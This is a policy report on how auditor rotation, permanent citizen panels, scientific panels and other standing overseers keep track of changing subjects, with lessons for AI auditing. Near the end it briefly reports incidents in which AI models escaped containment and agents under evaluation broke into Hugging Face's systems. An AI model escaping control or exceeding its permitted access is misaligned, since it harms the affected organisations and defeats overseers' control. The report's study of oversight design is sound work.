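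The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator that inspects audit firms, also considered requiring firm rotation. It asked for public comment in August 2011. Most companies and auditors that replied opposed the idea, citing the cost and the loss of knowledge. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid the board from requiring firm rotation. The bill never became law, but the board dropped the project soon afterwards.

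### Five years with the same partner

Until 2017, US companies did not have to name their audit partners, so researchers could rarely tell when one had changed. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential PCAOB records on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. These clients accounted for 85% of the market value of all companies registered with the US securities regulator. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), reaches the same main conclusions. It covers 2,385 mandatory partner rotations, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020).

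Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so the researchers used several substitutes:

- **Accruals** are amounts that a company records before any cash changes hands, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. Managers can distort these estimates, so unusually large accruals may point to a lenient auditor.
- **Restatements** are corrections to accounts that the auditor had approved.
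- **Warnings** are an auditor's statements that a company may not survive or that its financial controls are weak.
- **Fraud scores** come from formulas based on past cases of manipulation.
- **Inspection findings** are faults that the PCAOB or the audit firm's own reviewers found in the audit itself.

On nearly all these measures, quality did not change on average between a partner's first year and fifth. The result for accruals is precise enough that Gipper and colleagues could have detected a yearly change of less than 0.1% of a company's total assets. Audits appeared to improve with a partner's tenure in a simpler analysis, but the trend disappeared when they accounted for more differences between clients and for how long the firm had served each one.

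The inspection findings test more directly whether auditors did their job, but they are less conclusive. The PCAOB inspected only about a tenth of the audits and found faults in 34% of those. The study's estimates are consistent with that rate falling by about 5 percentage points between a partner's first and fifth years, rising by about 9, or anything in between. In the firms' own reviews, serious faults became more common by 0.8 percentage points a year, compared with an average rate of 8.8%, but that could be due to chance. The study therefore gives stronger evidence against a decline in the reliability of accounts than against a decline in auditors' diligence.

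Only restatement announcements departed from the flat pattern. Companies announced a restatement in 6% of years on average, and more often in the first two years after a rotation. New partners may have been finding old errors, which would be a fresh-look effect. But accounts from a partner's later years were no more likely to need correcting than those from earlier years, so there is no sign that the old partners had grown careless. The new partners' own accounts didn't need fewer corrections either.

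Some decline may be hidden because audit firms replaced some partners before their fifth year. In the working paper, 38% of partner changes came before the legal limit, some for ordinary reasons such as retirement or promotion. Severe inspection findings were 14 percentage points more likely than usual before the unexplained changes. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, also link early changes to restatements and inspection findings. If firms removed partners whose work was poor, those who stayed five years were better than average, and their results would understate how much long tenure harms other partners' work.

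A client can also push for an early change because it finds its auditor too strict. Arthur Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron's audit, and KPMG took Ronald Safran off the audit of Xerox, where he had challenged aggressive accounting. An AI developer that could ask for a more agreeable lead examiner might use rotation in the same way.

### Shadowing the outgoing partner

Partner rotation is a fairly small disruption. At the median client in the PCAOB data, the lead partner worked 293 hours, about 4.5% of the total. Audit firms also spend money to smooth the change. In a new partner's first year, the audit took 2.2% more hours than in the third year, while the fee for a given amount of work was 1.4% lower. The fee cut was clear only in cities where audit firms competed strongly, presumably because clients there could threaten to leave. Fees recovered later in the partner's term.

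Lead partners also spent less time on a client as their term went on, working about 15% fewer hours in the fifth year than in the third. They may have become more efficient or less careful, and the hours alone don't show which. But all partners' total hours rose slightly in the final year. Gipper and colleagues attribute this to "shadowing", in which the next partner works alongside the outgoing one. They had heard that this preparation can begin up to two years before the next partner takes over.

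The pattern is clearest when large and small clients are compared. At large clients, partners' total hours were about 4% higher in the outgoing partner's final year than in the third, and the new lead partner then needed no extra time. At small clients, hours did not clearly increase before the change, and the new lead partner worked about 6% more hours in the first year. So the new partner has to learn the client either way, but shadowing lets them do it while the old partner can still answer questions.

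This evidence is indirect because the records don't show who shadowed whom. The figures for all partners and for lead partners also come from different years, because the PCAOB changed what it collected. Shadowing requires a departure date known well in advance, so it can't help after a sudden resignation.

Shadowing may partly explain why the fresh-look gain is small. A successor who spends months learning how the previous partner handled the audit may adopt the same assumptions. Newcomers in March's simulation similarly lost their value once they had absorbed the official beliefs. Replacing the lead and review partners together brought slightly more signs of a fresh look. In the first year, announced restatements were about 2 percentage points more likely than after other partner changes, and warnings about weak controls were about 1 point more likely.

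An AI oversight body could try to get both benefits by handing over facts before judgements. The outgoing examiner could brief the successor on the developer's systems and contacts, but wait until the successor has tested the current model before saying which risks the examiner considers settled. Nobody appears to have tested such a handover in financial auditing.

### Failures after a change of auditor

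Changing the whole firm is harder than changing only the partner. The PCAOB data include 431 firm changes. In the first year, the new firm worked about 9% more hours than a firm that had only changed its partner, and charged about 15% less for a given amount of work. PCAOB inspectors were also about 14 percentage points more likely to find faults in its audit. The gap closed by about the fourth year. Gipper and colleagues think the new firms didn't yet know their clients well enough.

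However, these companies chose to change audit firms, and many were already in trouble. Restatements and warnings about weak controls were more common than usual in the year before a switch. Some of the later inspection findings may therefore be due to difficult clients rather than inexperienced auditors.

Countries that made firm rotation compulsory offer a better comparison, because the law decides when the auditor leaves. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s, and for most of that time the limit was nine years. Cameran and colleagues (2014) used records of fees and hours from Italian audit firms and found that new firms initially worked more hours for lower fees, and that accounts were of lower quality in a firm's first three years with a client than in later years. A South Korean study by Kwon and colleagues (2010) also found start-up costs and low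 initial prices.

The Italian result suggests that a new firm needs a few years to learn a client, which is roughly how long the gap in inspection findings lasted in the United States. Neither result shows whether firm rotation is worthwhile overall. Comparing the early and late years of one auditor's term shows what is lost when a new auditor starts, but not what would have happened if the previous auditor had stayed for 20 years.

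Some studies find problems even when only the partner changes. Robert Whited of North Carolina State University and three colleagues searched 1.3 million company filings and identified 171 mandatory partner changes between 2003 and 2019. Their paper, *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* (2020), reports no benefit from a new partner's fresh look and some evidence that misstatements became more likely after a rotation, particularly when the firm was also fairly new to the client. That makes sense if a firm's files and staff normally help a new partner catch up. But misstatements are rare and the sample is small, and the researchers urge caution.

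A firm's knowledge of a client may not fully replace a partner's. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* (Sharma, Tanyi and Litt, 2017) found that audits cost more and took longer after a partner changed. The effects appeared again at later rotations, when the firm had known the client for years. The higher costs contradict the fall in fees in the PCAOB data. One likely reason is that Sharma and colleagues could not see who the partners were and assumed that each stayed for exactly five years. Early changes are common, so some of the rotations they studied probably happened in a different year than assumed.

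### Why other studies find a fresh-look gain

Several studies find that new partners improve audits. Laurion and colleagues (2017) identified partners from US companies' correspondence with the securities regulator and found more announced restatements after a rotation, which agrees with the PCAOB data. The disagreement is mostly about how to interpret this, since investors learn of an old mistake from an announcement but can infer little about whether the latest accounts are better.

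In China, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) had a more direct measure, the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required more corrections in a new partner's first year and in the outgoing partner's last year. Partners may be more careful when they know that a colleague is about to see their work. If so, some of the benefit of a fresh look comes before the new examiner arrives, and an oversight body might get it by announcing that a second team will review the files.

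Other studies may have found different results because partners could stay longer. A study of US not-for-profit organisations by Fitzgerald and colleagues (2015) found signs that long-serving partners reported fewer weaknesses in financial controls. The law doesn't require partners to rotate at these organisations, and audit firms that set their own limits usually choose seven years. The PCAOB data stop at five years, so they wouldn't show a decline that begins in the sixth. The flat pattern in those data therefore can't show that five years is the best limit or that a limit is necessary.

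Whether a tenure limit looks harmless or useless may also depend on what else keeps auditors honest. Gipper and colleagues suggest that US audit quality may hold up because investors, analysts and regulators watch companies closely and audit firms fear being sued. In Gujarat, by contrast, a three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting.

### What AI law has borrowed

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms, including the algorithms they use to recommend and remove content. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 37, which Prighter's *Independent audit* reproduces, bars a firm that has audited the same company for more than ten consecutive years, but sets no separate limit for the person in charge of the audit. The firm must not have sold the company related non-audit services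 in the year before the audit, and must agree not to do so in the year after it. Its fees may not depend on the audit's result.

More detailed rules protect other kinds of continuity. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) calls for the period each audit covers to start no later than the end of the previous audit's period, so that a change of auditor leaves no gap. Auditors should also use information from earlier audits when identifying risks. Scrutiny and some of the records can therefore continue even when a firm has to leave.

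No auditor can have reached the ten-year limit yet, because the first audits came out in 2024, but early results show why the effect of tenure will be hard to judge. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article in the audit firm KPMG's magazine Compact, reports that auditors gave a negative verdict on 11% of the obligations they checked in the first year and 6% in the second. The article describes this as an improvement in compliance, which it may well be, but the auditors could also have become less attentive. Restaurant inspectors in Florida also reported fewer violations on their second visit, and much of that drop seemed to come from reduced attention. Only repeat checks by another auditor could distinguish between these explanations.

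In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers that build the most capable models and have annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including by following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks.

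The auditor must have demonstrated competence and must have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The audit report must list everyone who took part, explain how the auditor handles conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The act doesn't limit how long a firm or a lead auditor may serve, or stop a developer from replacing an auditor after an unwelcome report.

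Under a California law signed in September, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI developers, but developers do not have to hire them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency has until 2028 to write the criteria. The organisations must be free from the developers' control. They may charge developers market rates for assessments but may not accept fees that depend on the result. The law sets no rotation limit. According to CIO Dive, a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors with its own independence standards.

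A stricter version is under discussion in Congress. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require large developers to hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) argues that private organisations can adapt faster than a federal regulator. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* and a bill in the Minnesota Legislature would create similar state licences.

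| Rules | How often | Limits on money and other work | Limit on tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US financial audits | Yearly | Bans on financial interests, result-dependent fees and many other services | Lead and review partners: 5 years |
| EU Digital Services Act | At least yearly | No result-dependent fees; no related services for a year before or after | Audit firm: 10 consecutive years |
| Illinois act | Yearly from 2028 | No financial interest on either side; no result-dependent fees | None |
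| California's SB 813 | Voluntary | No result-dependent fees; freedom from the developer's control | None |
| Draft federal act | Twice a year | For regulators to decide | For regulators to decide |

Under the draft federal act, an auditing organisation would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete or if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. It would also have to tell the government within seven days of concluding that a change to a model had invalidated an earlier finding. This would be easiest if it had stayed in touch with the developer between audits. A newly appointed auditor would have to understand its predecessor's findings well enough to know when they no longer held.

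Brundage and colleagues propose broader safeguards than Illinois has adopted. Auditors would disclose all their financial ties to developers, and standard contract terms would prevent developers from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and auditors would have to wait a set period before starting the new job. Brundage and colleagues also propose other ways of paying auditors, to make them less dependent on the companies they examine. None of these measures limits how long an audit firm can keep a client, but several address the reasons a long relationship might weaken the auditor's independence.

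If an auditor is lenient with a developer to keep the contract, changing who pays the auditor would help more than rotation. But disclosure and waiting periods don't help when an auditor has stopped noticing problems.

### Few qualified auditors and many model versions

Large accounting firms can replace a lead partner because they have many others. An organisation that audits AI models may have only a few people qualified to lead the work, and each may know things about a developer that nobody else on the team does. Losing one of them could be more like changing firms than changing partners. Gipper and colleagues found that the link between poor audits and early partner changes was stronger where the local office was less constrained. A firm with no spare partners may have to leave a weak one in place and would also struggle to pay for shadowing.

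Firm rotation is harder still when few organisations qualify. If only two could audit a particular developer, they could take turns, but each might hesitate to expose the other's mistakes, knowing that the other would one day review its work and perhaps hand the client back. A rule against selling other services could further reduce the number of eligible auditors, because specialist organisations often test models for developers that might later need an audit.

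Audits by a group of organisations might ease the problem. The EU's rules allow this if each organisation is independent in its own right, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it when no single auditor has all the necessary expertise. If the members joined in different years, they would reach the ten-year limit at different times. The experts in cyberattacks could leave one year and the experts in biology a few years later, so that someone who knew the developer always remained.

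The ten-year limit looks long for AI. Anthropic, a leading developer, was founded only in 2021, so a firm that had audited it from the beginning could still stay for several more years. If a developer makes six material changes a year, as in the earlier illustration, one firm could audit about 60 versions before it had to leave. But the number of versions isn't a good basis for a limit, because an auditor becomes familiar with the developer's staff and explanations, which may stay the same through many releases.

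A better objection is that a ten-year limit first applies after ten annual audits, which is too late to prevent the kind of inattention that inspection records suggest. That inattention appeared by an inspector's second or third visit. The limit can still stop a firm from keeping a client indefinitely, but rotating the lead auditor every few years, or having a second team repeat part of each audit, would address inattention sooner.

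The five-year partner limit is better supported, but the evidence comes from a system in which the PCAOB inspects the auditors. No equivalent body inspects AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors", and the draft federal act would let the government order a further audit to reproduce an earlier result. Illinois has neither arrangement. Developers there will choose and pay their auditors, with no routine check on the quality of the work. This is closer to Gujarat's original system than to US financial auditing.

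The Illinois act may at least make the effects of tenure easier to study. It will require a list of personnel from the first report, whereas US researchers had to wait until 2017 for companies to name their audit partners. If developers don't redact the names, researchers could compare what an audit team finds in its first year with what it finds later.

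## Permanent panels of citizens and experts

Panels of citizens or scientists also have to keep up with a changing subject, although they give advice instead of checking whether an organisation complies with a standard.

Most citizens' assemblies are single events. Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, note that many get little or no follow-up, which makes it hard to tell whether they have any influence. Since 2019, several European cities and regions have made their assemblies permanent. In the best-known cases, the mandate and staff continue while the citizens change often.

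### East Belgium's council and assemblies

East Belgium, the German-speaking Community of Belgium, has about 80,000 residents and a parliament that makes law on subjects such as health and education. In 2019 the parliament set up a standing Citizens' Council of 24 people, which chooses topics and calls a new citizens' assembly for each one. According to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), assembly members are drawn at random from residents over 16 who hold no public office, and council members are drawn at random from people who have already sat in an assembly. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025) report in *The Ostbelgien Model* that a third of the council's seats change hands after each assembly, so the whole council can be replaced within three assemblies.

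After an assembly reports, its members disband and the council takes over the follow-up. The responsible parliamentary committee must respond to the recommendations and, within a year, hold another public meeting on what has come of them. The original law only required parliament to keep the council informed in writing, but in practice council members now arrange meetings with ministers and sit in on committee meetings to follow what happens to the recommendations.

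At least one subject has come up more than once. In 2022 an assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. The later group may have taken up the subject independently, since many European parents and teachers were worried about phones by then.

Influence on policy is harder to establish. Mehr Demokratie, which campaigns for this kind of democracy, reports in *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* that parliament adopted 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies in whole or in modified form, but modifications can include major changes. Gebauer and colleagues analysed 44 recommendations from the first two assemblies, on care and on inclusive education, in more detail. Politicians fully supported 8 of them (18%), partly supported 18, refused 9, and replied that the other 9 existed already. They made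 major changes to 11 of the 18 they partly supported, sometimes enough to alter the purpose. Even the recommendations they fully supported often matched reforms already under way.

Some of those nine replies probably reflect how little a new panel knows. *Observation report on the second citizens' assembly of the permanent citizens' dialogue* (Niessen, Gebauer and colleagues, 2022) records attendance falling from 24 at the first session to 22, 13 and 14 at the next three. Most of those who stopped coming cited the coronavirus. At the end of the third weekend, some members still couldn't say what one of the main public services for disabled people did, and some didn't know what would happen to their recommendations.

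The people who ran the assemblies seem to have learned more from one to the next. The moderator followed the observers' earlier advice to use more small groups. Unlike citizens at the first assembly, those at the second saw the politicians' replies in advance and were better prepared to argue. The third assembly apparently started with more members to allow for drop-out. The permanent secretary, a parliamentary employee, and the returning observers carried these lessons from one set of citizens to another. However, the observers have followed the project since its conception and wrote the 2022 report at the secretary's request, so they are not entirely detached.

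Follow-up also takes staff time. Parliament had planned one to three assemblies a year, but reduced this to about one because staff and council members were struggling to follow several sets of recommendations at once. Another amendment requires at least one topic to come from parliament's own leadership. Velghe and colleagues see some benefit in this, since politicians may pay more attention to advice they asked for, but think it worth watching how much control over the agenda passes to parliament, whose follow-up the council monitors.

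### Paris and Brussels

Paris adopted an extended version of the East Belgian model in October 2021, according to *The "Assemblée Citoyenne de Paris" as an institutionalized model of deliberative democracy* by FIDE, the nonprofit that proposed the design. In Paris the main assembly is itself permanent, and the city renews it with successive groups of residents. DemocracyNext's *How a permanent Citizens' Assembly in Paris passed a bill into law* describes the group that worked from September 2023 to April 2024. Some members wrote a bill on homelessness, one of three subjects the mayor had offered, while others worked on greening the city, which the members had chosen themselves.

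The city council adopted the bill in July 2024. In *From Recommendations to Implementation*, Chwalisz highlights the last stage, in which members worked with politicians and civil servants to turn their recommendations into legal text. Chwalisz helped design the assembly, so this account may be partial, but the bill did become law, which most assemblies have not achieved. The weak point is implementation, because citizens who write a law in their final months will have left by the time the city puts it into practice, and a later group has to take an interest in their work.

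According to Mehr Demokratie's *Paris*, the third assembly proposed permanent assemblies for the city's districts, and in 2025 a working group of assembly members, district politicians and officials drew up a framework for them.

Democracy Technologies' *Brussels permanent citizens assembly on climate* explains that each year a new group of about 100 residents spends three to four months on part of the region's climate policy, and a small committee of them then tracks the government's response. After the first round, ten volunteers had 80 recommendations to follow up. One of them, quoted in Missions Publiques' *Citizens' Climate Assembly of Brussels, 1st Cycle Report*, called the experience pioneering but sometimes "frustrating". The committee had trouble finding a clear direction, and members struggled to understand officials' jargon. She also praised the group's rigorous methods.

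Ten volunteers can check whether a minister has kept a promise, but they are less well placed to decide whether the original recommendation still makes sense after circumstances change. People who volunteer for extra meetings may no longer represent the hundred panel members, let alone the city. A committee could ask the next full panel to decide such questions. Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies (2026) suggests including citizen follow-up committees from the outset in any permanent assembly it creates.

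An assembly set up as permanent may also not last. East Belgium's law requires parliament to keep holding assemblies after an election, but Velghe and colleagues doubt that the arrangements in Brussels and Wallonia are as secure.

### When lay members become insiders

Long service would let citizens follow a subject without relying on a secretary or a committee. But people who serve for years pick up officials' vocabulary and their sense of what is realistic. Learmonth, Martin and Warwick (2009), in *Ordinary and Effective*, describe this as a catch-22 in British health care. Managers want members of the public who are typical enough to speak for others and skilled enough to be useful, but acquiring the skills makes them less typical.

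A former participant in East Belgium's assemblies now sits in its parliament. In a debate on follow-up covered by the regional broadcaster BRF, she said she knew from experience that not every recommendation can become policy. She may well be right, but a member of the governing party made much the same point in that debate.

Few studies have measured this change directly. Juries provide indirect evidence because some jurors have served before. *Juror Experience and Jury Verdicts* (Dillehay and Nietzel, 1985) examined 175 criminal trials and found that juries with more experienced members were somewhat more likely to convict. Experienced jurors weren't assigned to cases at random, so their experience may not explain the difference. The finding also doesn't show that they were wrong.

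Survey researchers have better data on a related problem, panel conditioning, in which answering questions repeatedly changes people's later answers. The US government interviews households eight times for its monthly employment survey. Each month's sample includes people on their first interview and people on their eighth, and both groups should represent the whole country. Yet *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias* (Krueger, Mas and Niu, 2017) reports that in the first half of 2014 the unemployment rate was 7.5% among first-time respondents and 6.1% among those on their last interview. Some of this gap comes from differences in who keeps answering rather than from conditioning.

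Being asked questions can change people's behaviour too. *Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior* (Zwane and colleagues, 2011) compared Kenyan households asked about child diarrhoea every two weeks with households asked every six months. The households surveyed every two weeks reported less diarrhoea and treated more of their drinking water. An earlier survey made no detectable difference in two of the paper's other studies, both on small loans, so the effect depends on the subject.

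A citizen who gives an opinion on a chatbot every few months will probably start to notice news about chatbots. This helps if the panel's job is to spot changes, but it weakens the panel's claim to represent the public. An organiser could ask a new random sample the same questions each time and measure how far the standing members' answers have moved from the sample's. That would also show whether the members changed their minds because they know more about the system or because public opinion shifted.

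### NICE's Citizens Council

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the British health service on which treatments to provide. In 2002 it created a Citizens Council of 30 people to advise on moral questions, such as how it should use data from patients' records. A minister told parliament that a recruitment company advertised for applicants, then chose members through random selection and telephone interviews (Hansard, 2002). Members served for up to three years and about a third left each year, so most members at any meeting had attended one before.

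The council met in the style of a jury to answer a question that NICE set, and its report went to NICE's board. An evaluation of the early meetings, *Citizens at the Centre* (2006), found encouraging results at the second and third. The improvement may have come from the members' growing experience, from changes that NICE and the facilitators made to the format, or from the substantial advice that the evaluators gave NICE between those two meetings.

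A little evidence suggests that the members didn't simply adopt the institution's language. iDSI's *The NICE Citizens Council* (2016) quotes a NICE associate director who valued a later report because it used the members' own words instead of "official" terminology. The comment addresses the question directly, but it is weak evidence because it is praise from a colleague of the people receiving the advice. NICE later stopped convening the council and now recruits members of the public for separate dialogues.

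NICE's policy *Appointments to advisory bodies* allows chairs and core members of its technical committees to serve for up to ten years in all, usually in three-year terms. Time on another committee that produces the same kind of guidance counts towards the limit. Experts on a particular topic join only while the committee is working on it. An AI panel could copy this division, with core members who remember previous versions of a system and specialists who join when a new version can do something new.

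### Public panels on AI

In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents over three weekends to discuss AI. They wrote recommendations for European policy and disbanded. East Belgium's fourth assembly discussed digitalisation at about the same time, and the regional government presented its digital strategy to the members in March 2024. According to Mehr Demokratie, the strategy took up several of their recommendations, including events for parents and ways to deal with public offices online and on paper. The standing council could follow up these promises, but the promises concerned public services, not the behaviour of any AI model.

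Other organisers have returned to AI more than once. The AI developer Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on a forum about chatbots in 2023 and another about AI agents in 2024. The participants came from different countries each time, so the results can't show how anyone's view of a product developed. Meta also decided what to ask about.

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, comes closest to regular public scrutiny. In its Global Dialogues, which began in 2024, roughly a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI online and respond to each other's answers. The organisation has run several rounds a year and repeated some questions, so it can follow trends in trust or chatbot use. Because the questions are mostly about AI in general, a change in the answers could reflect new models, news coverage or a different mix of participants.

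No panel appears to have returned to the same AI system after it changed. Doing so would be useful because citizens may care about changes that engineers consider minor. Suppose a panel accepts a school's AI tutor on condition that it never discusses a pupil's private life. A new system prompt that makes the tutor friendlier might not affect any safety score, but it could lead pupils to confide in the tutor. A standing council like East Belgium's could review a list of such changes and decide which justify calling a new assembly.

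No one seems to have given the same task to a standing panel and a fresh one, whether of citizens or experts. The evaluations in Belgium and Britain follow one kind of panel without a comparison group, so they can't distinguish what members gained by staying from what the staff learned. A test could be fairly simple. An organiser could recruit 75 people by lot and randomly assign 15 to a standing panel that examines five successive versions of a chatbot. The other 60 would form four new panels, one for each version after the first. Every panel would have the same amount of time and the same experts, and would look for changes that the organiser already knew about.

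If the standing panel found more of them, its members' memory might be the reason, or they might have become better at testing chatbots. The organiser could give some of the new panels their predecessors' notes to measure how much of the advantage records can supply. With only a few panels in each group, one talkative member could decide the result, so the organiser would have to repeat the experiment several times.

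### Scientific panels for the EU and the UN

Long service is less of a problem for scientists on an expert panel than for members of a citizen panel, because nobody expects the scientists to be typical members of the public. Familiarity, capture and the loss of many members at once remain risks.

| Body | Members | Term | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act scientific panel | 60 | Two years, renewable | Alert the regulator to a risk; ask it to demand information from developers |
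| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 | Three years; no rule on renewal | Publish reports and briefs |
| International AI Safety Report | About 100 contributors | None fixed; the team forms for each edition | Publish reports and updates |
| US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Up to 15 | Four years, renewable | Review reactor safety and publish its advice |

The EU panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed the panel's members on 1 June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) gives their terms as two years, so all 60 terms end together in mid-2028 unless the Commission renews some of them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets no limit on how often a member can be renewed, though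 the chair and vice-chair can be renewed only once. If a member leaves early, the Commission chooses a replacement for the rest of the term, usually from a reserve list, and must aim for "continuity of expertise".

Members of the EU's scientific panel may not work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Their main power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a risk at EU level. More than half the members (at least 31 of 60) must vote for it. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert and may close it without acting. An alert can also lead the Commission to evaluate the model or place stricter obligations on its developer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

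To see a developer's documents, the panel member leading a task needs the support of 20 members, a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse. If it agrees, only that member and the contributors to the task get access, and only for a limited time. These limits protect trade secrets, but they also mean that members who examine the next version of a model may not know what their colleagues saw in the last one. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre provide the panel's secretariat, so the officials the panel advises will hold much of its institutional memory. The Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested, which gives them little reason to spend weeks on an alert of their own.

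It is too early to judge the panel's results. After a special meeting in October 2026, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had escaped containment. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to explain how they had changed their safety practices as a result. If the panel checks those answers against the companies' next models, it will be doing a kind of follow-up that the citizen panels on AI have not done.

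The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no such powers. In its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the General Assembly asked the panel to summarise existing research once a year without recommending particular policies. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, gives the members' term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. All 40 seats fall vacant on the same day, and the resolution contains no rule for renewing or staggering terms. During its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027 while the first members are still in office, the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel's mandate.

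The UN Scientific Panel on AI can respond to events by publishing short briefs between its annual reports. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the first, issued that September. The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It is a kind of event-triggered review, although it covers an incident and not a whole system. The UN's climate panel, by comparison, takes six or seven years over each assessment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the slower process allows extensive review of drafts, while the AI panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its reports.

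Funding may also limit the panel's continuity. The resolution provides for a secretariat "within existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objects that three high-income governments and a private fund built on technology wealth pay for a panel that warns about concentrated power. Members must disclose conflicts of interest and update their disclosures, but that doesn't make the panel less dependent on its donors.

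The International AI Safety Report is older than either panel. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in November 2023, and its first two full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Its writers have no fixed terms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired both editions, but the lead writers changed. Because a year was too long to wait between editions, the team also published two short updates in the autumn of 2025.

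Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists him as a member. One person can thus carry knowledge between three bodies whose formal terms don't fully overlap. That helps continuity but makes the bodies less independent. If all three reach the same conclusion, their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than three separate opinions would be.

### The reactor committee

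The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards dates from the 1950s, so it has had much longer to build institutional memory. It now advises the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Its members are mostly part-time experts from outside the agency. Their four-year terms are staggered, so newcomers join colleagues who have already reviewed several reactors.

An early dispute led to the committee's legal protection. In 1956 it warned the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that there was not enough evidence that a new type of reactor would be safe at its planned site near Detroit. The commission approved construction anyway and at first kept the committee's letter from the public. Congress responded in 1957 by writing the committee into law and requiring it to review applications for power reactors in public reports. The Detroit reactor partly melted in 1966, after a loose piece of metal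 blocked the flow of coolant. The accident released little radiation, and it doesn't prove that the committee had foreseen that fault.

The committee also carried problems from one review to the next by publishing a list of safety questions that affected many reactors. It began the list in 1972 and updated it as the regulator resolved the questions. A similar list for AI might record that a kind of jailbreak had worked on several developers' models, so that anyone reviewing a new model would know to try it. This list would need updating far more often, since developers replace models in months and a reactor runs for decades.

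The example is encouraging but doesn't settle how long experts should stay. Nobody has compared the committee's advice with that of a new group reviewing the same reactor, and the committee has always had a permanent staff and the regulator's files to draw on. Its legal status also gives it only partial protection. The president could not abolish it without Congress, but a presidential order in May 2025 told the NRC to cut the committee's staff and functions to the minimum the law requires and to confine its licensing reviews to new or noteworthy issues.

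## Case histories from aviation, banking and cybersecurity

After a serious failure, investigators can often read an overseer's files and question its staff. They can then trace how the overseer lost track of something, which counts of violations and recalls cannot show. Case histories are a poor guide to how often this happens, because hardly anyone investigates an overseer whose work has gone well. The overseers in the three cases below were all standing bodies, so none of them failed because a temporary team had disbanded.

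### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approved the first Boeing 737 in 1967. A manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft can apply to amend the existing approval instead of seeking a new one. It has to show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, meet the relevant standards. The FAA doesn't reassess the rest. Boeing applied to add the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of the aircraft, to the 737's approval in June 2012, and the FAA approved it in March 2017.

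In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157, and the FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States three days later. On both flights, software called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. In a later review, the FAA (2021) listed safety issues with the design, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its ability to reset itself and push the nose down repeatedly.

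Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then found during flight testing that the MAX also handled badly at low speed when close to a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. It extended MCAS to cover this and increased the maximum distance the software could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing made this material change while the FAA was still assessing the system.

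*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, gives the most detailed account of what the FAA knew about MCAS. The FAA set up the review after the crashes, with an independent chair and 28 members from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign regulators. The review concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but information about the software had reached separate groups in the agency in fragments, and many of the documents were revisions of paperwork for the previous 737. Boeing had not updated its certification plans or an early safety assessment to describe the low-speed version of MCAS. The draft operating manual for pilots no longer mentioned MCAS, so the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not fully understand it either.

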